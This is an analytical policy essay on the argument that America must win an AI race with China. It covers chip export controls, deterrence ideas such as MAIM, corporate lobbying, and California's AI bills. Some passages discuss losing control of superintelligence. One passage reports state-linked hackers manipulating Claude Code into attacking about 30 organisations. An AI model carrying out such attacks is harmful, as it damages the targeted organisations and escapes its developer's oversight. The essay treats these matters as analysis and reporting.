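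*2028* describes two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the loopholes, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who help to extend it. In the other, Washington does nothing, and Chinese models are a few months behind, widely used at home and cheap abroad. In the introduction, Anthropic warns that China might even overtake America in this case, but in the scenario itself China stays behind. The gap is about the same as Anthropic's estimate of today's, "at least several months". Neither scenario has China catching up despite tighter controls, or America staying ahead despite looser ones. Those cases would be the most useful to read about, since Anthropic wants to persuade people that the controls decide the outcome.

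In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wants the entente to use its lead to offer other countries a share of the benefits, backed by military superiority. He compares the offer to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, he argues, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by accepting too. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991". *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the Journal of Political Risk, says the offer is the new part of the plan, since the United States was already restricting chips. Amodei later added that he wants to deny China only military dominance, not the gains in science and medicine.

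Altman's argument is simpler than Aschenbrenner's. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 Washington Post article, he offered a choice between AI that the United States and its allies spread around the world and AI that authoritarian governments use to cement their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) describes this as a contest of "democratic AI" against "authoritarian AI". Altman recommended better security, more infrastructure, a trade policy for AI and new global norms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*. He also wanted a coalition under American leadership, and he complained in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) that Washington wasn't taking the matter seriously enough. His argument doesn't depend on a lead becoming permanent. It is mostly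 a claim about whose values the technology will carry, which is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's claim but much harder to check.

Critics of both men have attacked the choice itself. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one aren't the only possible futures. Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and points to what the American military is doing under the current president. Aschenbrenner's perfectly obedient robot police would obey an American strongman just as well. He is aware of the temptation to misuse such a force, and says he hopes the country can rely on the wisdom of the constitution's framers.

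### Winning without a finish line

Jensen Huang and David Sacks also want America to win, but for them winning means leading the market, whether or not AGI ever arrives. A country can lose this kind of lead gradually, as its firms lose customers. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts a dispute over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the Biden administration's restrictions. The Trump administration still blocked its sale to China, and Huang personally lobbied the president to relent, arguing, as Sacks did, that it is better to keep China dependent on American chips.

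The plan works only if dependence gives the seller power. In *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, council writer Sebastian Mallaby called complete independence in AI a crazy objective, since even the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. He preferred to focus on choke points, the parts of the supply chain where a country's position is strong. But a choke point gives a country leverage only if it is willing to cut off other countries, and Huang's policy is to keep selling. Cutting them off also gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

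Shortly after the DeepSeek essay, Amodei answered a question about Nvidia's argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said Huawei would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest, so he considered a horizon of 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant".

So a large part of the quarrel between Anthropic and Nvidia is a quarrel about dates. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, a million good chips sold to China in 2027 could matter enormously, and Huawei's market share in 2038 hardly at all. If it arrives in 2045, the controls will have given Huawei a protected home market for two decades. Anyone who supports strict controls *because of the race to powerful AI* is betting on an early date. (There are other reasons to support them, such as keeping good chips out of today's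 weapons.)

Anthropic has a second reply, which meets Nvidia's argument on its own terms. In Anthropic's more pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres in poorer countries with older Chinese chips, which they can spare because American chips serve the Chinese market. If Huawei sells everything it can make, as its small output suggests, each American chip sold in China may free a Chinese one for export. Those sales could then undermine a policy meant to have the world run on American hardware.

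Anthropic has adopted some of the market-share view. It describes competition on four fronts: the most capable models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but it also writes of locking in a lead while the window is open and says 2026 is likely to be the year America breaks away. If the competition has no end, these claims about a short window make sense only if early leads are very hard to reverse.

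### Would the advantage be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on how much AI speeds up military progress. If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, a two-year lead equals about 20 years of technology, roughly the coalition's advantage over Iraq. If AI only triples the pace, the same lead equals six years, and many armies have fought effectively with equipment six years older than the enemy's.

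Many AI researchers take the higher number seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of them gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of how long it takes to build military hardware such as submarines. In 1991 the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews. Sceptics cited in the paper point out that a country two years ahead in research still has to take its designs through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner admits that these steps could cause delays, but he expects robots to build the factories. His forecast therefore requires an industrial revolution as well as a scientific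 one within a lead of a few years.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that, against a country that has them, superintelligence could locate the quietest submarines, send mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers, and produce thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He gives Iran's attack on Israel in 2024 as an example of what good missile defence can do: the defenders stopped "99%" of some 300 missiles. If those had been nuclear warheads, about three would have got through. A government planning a disarming strike would want to be almost certain of doing better than that, using weapons never before used in war against an enemy that expected such an attack.

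Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They don't fully agree, writing that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rule out a disarming strike, but equally a good reason not to base a national strategy on one.

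Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that even a few months' lead in AI can be very useful in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Mozilla then fixed more Firefox security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities. But a lead becomes less useful as defenders fix bugs and rivals build similar models, so the leader has to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

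### Would a lead last?

In the simplest case, self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between two countries but leave the leader the same number of months ahead, although people often assume its lead would grow. Suppose two countries follow exactly the same path, one a year behind the other, and AI's capability on some scale doubles every six months. The leader's AI is then four times as capable as the follower's. If AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to one month, the leader's AI will be 4,096 times as capable after a year, but the follower will still reach the same point a year later.

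The leader can make its lead permanent only by using that year to stop the follower, by force or by threat, or by keeping the follower on a slower path. Aschenbrenner's argument relies mainly on force, and Anthropic's relies on the slower path. Anthropic writes that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage", meaning that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so finds better methods sooner.

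Amodei's figures give a rough idea of how much of a lead the extra chips provide. In the DeepSeek essay, he guesses that the cost of training a model of given ability falls to about a quarter each year. A country with the same methods but an eleventh of America's computing power would then wait about 21 months before it could train what America can train today. That falls within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. But the delay stays constant as long as the ratio of chips does, and it would be shorter if the follower's supply were growing. It would lengthen year after year only if new methods did not reach the follower.

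American AI advances do reach China, and the people who want to protect the American lead explain how. Anthropic says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Aschenbrenner thinks somebody could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Amodei also expects American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they hadn't already found. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic sensibly conclude that security should be much better. But the leaks are also evidence against a permanent lead, and stopping them would take an unusual degree of secrecy.

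Another of Aschenbrenner's own examples weakens his argument that a lead in AI would be permanent. To warn against complacency about China, he recalls that Google looked hopelessly behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He could answer that AI wasn't doing the research then and soon will be, and that may turn out to be right. But no developer has yet gained a permanent lead by using AI to do the research, so the argument for permanence is still a prediction.

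### What the rival does in the meantime

If the advantage would be decisive and lasting, and Beijing knows it, then Beijing has good reason to act rather than wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is based on this reasoning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, as summarized in the AI Safety Newsletter, argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control. If the state keeps control, it can undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, everybody is in danger, including the rivals. Either outcome is bad for the rivals, so they will probably threaten to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack, and carry out the threat if they have to. The paper calls this Mutual Assured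 AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes because the other would strike back. The paper expects rivals to resist a bid for monopoly, but it doesn't oppose competition as such, and the Center for AI Safety promotes the strategy as a way to ensure American leadership.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in places. Governments can count missiles and can hardly mistake a launch, but AI is hard to count, and its abilities are hard to measure, as Rendall and colleagues note. Two governments might therefore look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it had become a mortal threat. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that sabotage would work reliably, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk, as the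 United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the other side's AI was improving explosively. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable one.

If superintelligence would give a country an advantage large enough to justify a race, its rivals would also have a strong reason to sabotage the effort. Someone who expects a modest advantage needn't worry much about sabotage, but has much less reason to race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that describing AI as a struggle for national survival does some harm itself, because it encourages governments to treat it as one.

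Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and proposes a deal in response. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race to superintelligence, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and proliferation. China would have to trust the United States to keep a promise it could by then break with impunity. Rendall and colleagues find that the proposal also assumes that China wouldn't attack before the deal was offered, that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care about having a safety regime.

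The history doesn't much support his argument either, because most of the nuclear agreements that worked were between rivals that could already destroy each other. He says America built the nuclear non-proliferation regime in this way, by offering help with peaceful uses from a position of strength. But Atoms for Peace began in 1953, four years after the first Soviet bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. In 1946, when the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused.

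### Why some people want a lead anyway

The title of Rendall and colleagues' paper names three risks: being overtaken, starting a war, and nobody staying in control of the AI. Ignoring safety is quicker than attending to it, so whoever ignores it gains an advantage in a close race. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials might come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences.

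Most people who want a democratic lead accept that a close race is dangerous, and they think a bigger lead is the remedy. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if America is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two sides are level, he said, neither dares to stop, and people who oppose AI safety laws on the ground that China would jump ahead are "absolutely correct". He would rather widen the gap with chip controls than by rushing, because rushing leaves less time to be careful. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, likewise calls for the armed forces to help the free world win and to guard against the dangers the winner would still face.

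Aschenbrenner and Amodei also doubt that a treaty could end the race. Aschenbrenner writes that arms control in the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more gained very little. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, he argues, a country could win with a secret crash programme, and no government could trust the others not to start one. Amodei is a little more hopeful. He thought that agreements might make things 10% safer and that governments should pursue them for that reason, but that two hostile powers would stop only if there were compelling evidence of a danger to them all. In early 2025, he didn't think such evidence existed. Anthropic now supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best when America has a large advantage.

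This plan makes a lot of sense. If a country distrusts its rival and can't yet control the technology, some spare time is better than none. But the plan works only if the lead is long enough and somebody is willing to use it for safety work. If America's lead in May 2026 was several months, as Anthropic estimated, six months of safety work would use up most or all of it. And a developer's nearest competitor is usually in the same country, so a company that pauses may lose customers even if China gains nothing. Amodei's solution is the law, which can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic alike. In his version, a national lead improves safety only if American rules make American companies use it for that purpose, whereas others have cited the race with China as a reason to have fewer rules.

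## What the companies have asked governments for

In 2017, years before ChatGPT existed, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. The New Yorker later reported the meetings, and Transformer quotes an official who concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). When officials pressed Altman for proof, he answered "I've heard things", according to *Did Sam Altman Mislead US Officials* (Somatirtha). All of these accounts rely on the New Yorker's, and therefore on officials' memories of old conversations.

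China's State Council did publish a plan that year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, but a public plan to lead an industry is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI. Even if the programme had existed, officials would have had to ask why the money should go to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, when the original Manhattan Project was a government project.

Mark Zuckerberg cited competition with China to argue against restrictions in 2018, when the Senate questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His argument didn't involve AGI or a decisive lead. It is also weaker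 than it sounds, because a privacy law binds any company that serves American users, including Chinese ones. Such a law could have put Facebook at a disadvantage to them only in other markets or in developing the technology.

### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, Altman asked Congress to regulate AI through a new federal agency that would license and audit models, particularly those whose capabilities could pose significant risks. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, compares that appearance with his next one, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he told senators at that hearing that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. A licensing agency would presumably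 have required such vetting, so Altman was warning against something very close to his own 2023 proposal.

Altman said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", but he was less keen on rules than the other witnesses. Senator Maria Cantwell asked them whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop AI standards. The heads of the chip company AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave said yes, as did the president of Microsoft. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

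Altman described how use of ChatGPT had grown in two years. He said it had been a curiosity in 2023, but that more than 500 million people now used it every week and some scientists reported being two or three times as productive. That is a good reason to want more data centres, but it doesn't explain why he now considered a licence harmful rather than necessary. He gave no reason for that change in his opening remarks or his written testimony.

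In his written testimony in *Winning the AI Race*, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Someone who wanted licences for dangerous models in 2023 should want them more if AGI is less than four years off, unless he now thinks the danger is smaller or delay is more harmful. Competition with China is a reason to think delay is more harmful. Altman wrote that the future could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if an American-led AI built on democratic values "prevails over an authoritarian one". When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how far ahead America was, Altman answered "not a huge amount of time".

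The forecast was also easier to meet than it looked, because Altman's description of AGI was much less demanding than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In the same testimony, he called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". The Charter defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

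The audience and OpenAI's business had also changed. Cruz opened the hearing by condemning European-style regulation and President Biden's executive order, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. A witness who then asked for a licensing agency would have been contradicting the chairman. OpenAI was now building Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, so delay would cost it much more than before. The day before the hearing, it had also announced OpenAI for Countries, under which foreign governments would get help with their own data centres and invest in Stargate in return. The 2023 proposal had also suited OpenAI, since licences tend to keep small competitors out.

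Goldman notes a striking absence of references to safety in Altman's 2025 testimony, compared with dozens in 2023. The written version includes a short paragraph on safety, where Altman says that AGI must be safe to reach its potential. He also says that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly, but he does not ask for a rule requiring such testing.

### OpenAI's five requests

In early 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that the office received 8,755 comments. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's submission on 13 March. He starts from the premises that American companies are approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is "determined to overtake us by 2030". He then makes five groups of requests and gives a reason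 involving China for each.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | The reason involving China |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Protection from state laws on the security of frontier models, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| Export policy | A continued ban on advanced chips for China, no caps on computing power for friendly countries, and coordinated bans on Huawei's chips | China will push its own AI on countries that need tools and funding |
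| Copyright | Government support for training on copyrighted works without permission | Chinese developers will train on the same works anyway |
| Infrastructure | Loans, tax credits, government guarantees to buy computing power, and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the CCP |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval for AI tools, and money for custom models for classified work | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military |

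The preemption request is the most important for AI safety. OpenAI proposed a single "front door" in the Commerce Department, through which companies would share information about risks and the government would share classified intelligence about threats. Joining would be "purely voluntary", and companies that joined would be exempt from state laws like SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor had vetoed the previous September. Lehane acknowledges in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law. Companies that stayed out would still have to obey state laws, which gives them an incentive to join. But the proposal would not require participants to delay a dangerous model. If Congress had adopted it, the largest developers could have had no binding federal or state rules on frontier safety.

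Lehane complained of "781 and counting" AI bills in the states, but these were proposals, and most proposals never become law. The point about enforcement is better. A Chinese company that gives its model away online can ignore a California safety law that binds an American company with an office in San Francisco. Lehane did not estimate how much the American company would be slowed down.

The case for more electricity has better evidence. Lehane told Fox Business (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*) that America was ahead on talent and chips but that China's authoritarian system had let it build energy projects quickly. Anthropic, which disagrees with OpenAI on many issues, later told the Senate that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. In another submission that October, OpenAI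 (2025) called electricity a "strategic asset" that underpins America's advantage in AI. The March submission's claim that money would otherwise flow to the CCP is less clearly true, because an investor who can't get a permit in Texas may well invest in Norway or Abu Dhabi, or buy bonds.

The section on government adoption contains the request that has the least to do with China. Lehane says that federal security approval for a cloud service takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months commercially, and that there is no clear evidence the extra time protects anything. If he is right, the government should fix this regardless of what China does. His suggested criteria for a faster route include American incorporation and having a model of the company's own that ranks in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would easily meet these two criteria, but a small company selling a specialised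 tool built on someone else's model would not.

On exports, OpenAI took a middle position between Anthropic and Nvidia. It wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI chips, with China in the bottom tier, but move many more countries into the top tier. This suited OpenAI, which was about to offer data centres to foreign governments. The White House went further, and by the May hearing Trump had confirmed that he planned to rescind the rule.

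The submission mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. One reason may be that mentioning China persuades policymakers. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion piece critical of the industry, reports the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that policymakers who start out in favour of regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China, and begin to want American companies to win. Andreessen has an interest in the outcome, but he was describing his own lobbying, so his account is fairly good evidence of its effect.

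### The copyright request, step by step

American law lets people use copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances, under a doctrine called fair use. In early 2025 courts were still deciding whether it covers the training of AI models. OpenAI's argument about China runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted works, because the state supports them and is unlikely to respect foreign copyright.
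2. More data makes better models.
3. American companies may lose the right to train on copyrighted works under fair use.
4. If they do, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses".
5. So the government should defend that right, by weighing in on lawsuits and by working to stop other countries from imposing stricter rules on American companies.

The first step is plausible, although Lehane cites no source for it. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a company that loses fair use can still pay for access. OpenAI had already bought licences from publishers including News Corp and Axel Springer. Its best reply would be that it can't negotiate with the millions of people who have written something on the internet. Almost everything written in recent decades is under copyright, so a strict rule could put a very large amount of text out of reach in practice.

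Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and halving resources removes less than a third of that amount. This figure is only a rough guide to the effect of losing data, because data is only one of the resources and a good book may be worth more than its length suggests. But a company that believes the rule shouldn't also believe that losing part of its data would end the race, especially if it has many more chips than its rivals.

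The last step of OpenAI's argument also has a gap. Even if the danger is as great as OpenAI says, Congress could let developers train on anything and require them to pay authors a fixed rate, just as it has long let musicians pay a fixed rate to record other people's songs. American models would then have the same data as Chinese ones. In its submission, OpenAI doesn't consider this option or ask for a new statute. Its specific proposals, such as monitoring lawsuits and opening up government data, are mild given how much it says the country could lose.

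OpenAI also makes an ordinary legal argument that its models extract patterns from works and don't reproduce them for the public. This may be right regardless of China. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, made a similar case in his own submission, *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*. He argued that a ruling against fair use would go against precedent and that the government should be ready to act if it came. Like OpenAI, he appealed to American leadership in AI.

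### What the other companies asked for

Google's submission "largely echoed" OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). Meta has made much of its case through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group it funds. The group ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 about the AI race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Meta has spent more than $85 million on the group, according to Responsible Statecraft. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which has resisted tighter export controls.

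On 21 January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang still ran Scale AI, which already had a large contract with the Pentagon. He had earlier told a House subcommittee on the armed forces that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He said that the country that most rapidly and effectively put new technology into war-fighting would win. This may be true, but as a supplier to the armed forces, Wang had a commercial reason to say it either way.

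Anthropic's March 2025 submission instead called for tighter chip controls and government testing of powerful models. On 2 December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) gave the same timeline as Altman, saying that powerful AI would be built during the current administration. He said the most significant factor America could control was access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

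| Company | Lighter rules | Export controls or testing | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, fair use, faster permits and procurement | Keep the chip ban on China, loosen limits elsewhere; voluntary testing | Cheaper data, less liability, government customers, data centres abroad |
| Google | Relief from state laws, fair use | Looser export rules | Cheaper data, and foreign customers for its cloud computing |
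| Meta | No patchwork of state laws | Its trade association resisted tighter controls | Freedom to release open-weight models without state safety duties |
| Anthropic | None in its Senate testimony | Tighter controls on chips, equipment and access to models; voluntary testing standards | Weaker Chinese competitors, and rivals bound by limits it had already accepted |

Chhabra recommended that the government keep chips such as Nvidia's H200 from China, persuade allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment, and stop Chinese companies from using American computing power and models over the internet. He also proposed voluntary standards, agreed with allies, under which developers would test models before release and publish the results. So even Anthropic, at this hearing, asked for binding rules only on what China can obtain. According to Transformer, Chhabra was one of the people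 behind the 2022 chip restrictions and later became a technology adviser in Biden's White House, but he told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

"The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order," Chhabra told senators. Cruz had used the same sentence when he opened the hearing in May. Cruz then argued for light regulation at home and wide sales of American chips, while Chhabra argued for strict limits on what America sells. The sentence supports neither policy without a further assumption about which country the policy would slow down, and senators should have asked both men to defend their assumptions.

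Anthropic's interest is easiest to see in its request about access to models. In September 2025 the company stopped serving any business majority-owned by companies based in China, wherever the business was located, and Chhabra said it had put national security ahead of near-term profit. He then asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting such access across the industry. That would stop OpenAI and Google from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away. It would also make the policy work, because buyers banned by only one company can go to its competitors. Chhabra said openly that a natural result of his testing standards would be a stronger preference for American models in allied countries.

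His most vivid evidence was an attack Anthropic had detected that September. Hackers whom the company linked, with high confidence, to the Chinese state had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This is good evidence that AI is already useful for espionage. But the hackers used an American model, so a complete ban on chips wouldn't have stopped them. The case supports closer checks on who uses American models and what they do with them.

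### How much evidence public comments contain

Companies know more about AI than the officials who write rules for it. Some scholars worry that companies use this advantage to overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can check, which is usually called information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether this happens in public comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, issued by 10 agencies, and kept 2,664 after dropping those under two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the citations and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

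At equal length, comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other group except individuals. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of the comments from businesses cited the company's own material, but the other groups cited their own material about as much. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and more of these 38 were civil society groups than businesses.

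Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They think businesses rely more on their status and experience than on outside evidence. OpenAI's copyright argument fits that description because it gives no source for its central claim about China. Chhabra's testimony, which isn't a public comment, has 19 footnotes, including two to speeches by Xi Jinping. Senators can use these to check his claims, though the number of footnotes doesn't make the claims correct.

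The study can't settle much about the race argument because it didn't examine what commenters used each citation for, whether the sources were sound, or claims about China in particular. Its "business" category includes every kind of firm that commented on AI, so it may describe banks and hospital suppliers better than it describes OpenAI. The study also dropped short comments and copies, which excluded many ordinary people. Its example of two near-identical comments comes from people in the animation business protesting the "special carve outs" in copyright law that OpenAI and Google had asked for.

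They also don't know whether any of this evidence changed an official's mind. Few of the 40 proceedings have led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love suggests that they did so to protect the rules in court.

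## How the argument was used for and against particular laws

Bills are a better test of the race argument than public comments, because politicians eventually have to vote on, sign or veto them. Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate in 2018 was one of several early uses of the argument. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opponents of regulation cited an AI arms race with China against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a general AI accountability bill. Superintelligence had nothing to do with those debates, and it has played a surprisingly small part in later ones.

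| Measure | Who appealed to national competition | What they said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Investors and OpenAI, against it | China would take the lead; regulation belongs in Washington | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | OpenAI, for changes to it | Conflicting rules would slow American companies | Signed |
| Ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Republican politicians and the industry, for it | A patchwork of state laws would help China | Removed by the Senate |
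| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | President Trump, for it | America needs one framework to keep pace with China | Signed, but it can't repeal state laws |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Investors' political committees, against it and its author | State laws slow innovation and favour China | Signed in a weaker form |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress, 2026 | Its Republican sponsor, for it | America must remain the leader in AI | Pending |
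| Delay to the EU's AI Act, 2025–2026 | European chief executives, for it | Complex rules make European companies less competitive | Adopted |

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

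Investors made the bluntest appeal to national competition. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. He made the second step of the race argument without the first, that AGI is near, because his fear of Chinese dominance didn't depend on it.

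OpenAI made a milder case that August in a letter to Wiener, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rather than Altman. Kwon wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security and competitiveness, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. Kwon's point about federal responsibility is stronger, since a state has no intelligence service and can't negotiate with Beijing. But no federal bill with similar duties was close to passing in 2024, so the practical alternative to the California bill was no binding rule.

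The heads of two other frontier developers disagreed with OpenAI. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Musk said that California should probably pass it. Two months later Amodei published his plan for keeping democracies ahead of China, so he evidently didn't think the bill would make them fall behind. The largest developers had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. For a company that meant to keep its promise, the bill mainly added audits, paperwork and the risk of being sued.

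Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He didn't mention China, and he said he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's implications for national security. He mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state. His stated reasons may not be his real ones, but California's economy explains the veto at least as well as competition with China does.

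### SB 53

Wiener tried again the following year with SB 53, a much less demanding bill that dropped the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

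In August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom asking for "harmonised" rules, under which California would treat a company as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. He compared the contest over AI to the Space Race and asked how California's aerospace companies would have fared under a tangle of state regulations. The request was partly reasonable, because a company that has written a safety plan for the EU shouldn't have to write a different one for California. But the federal agreements would have been a poor substitute for a law about publishing, because they were voluntary and didn't require companies to publish anything.

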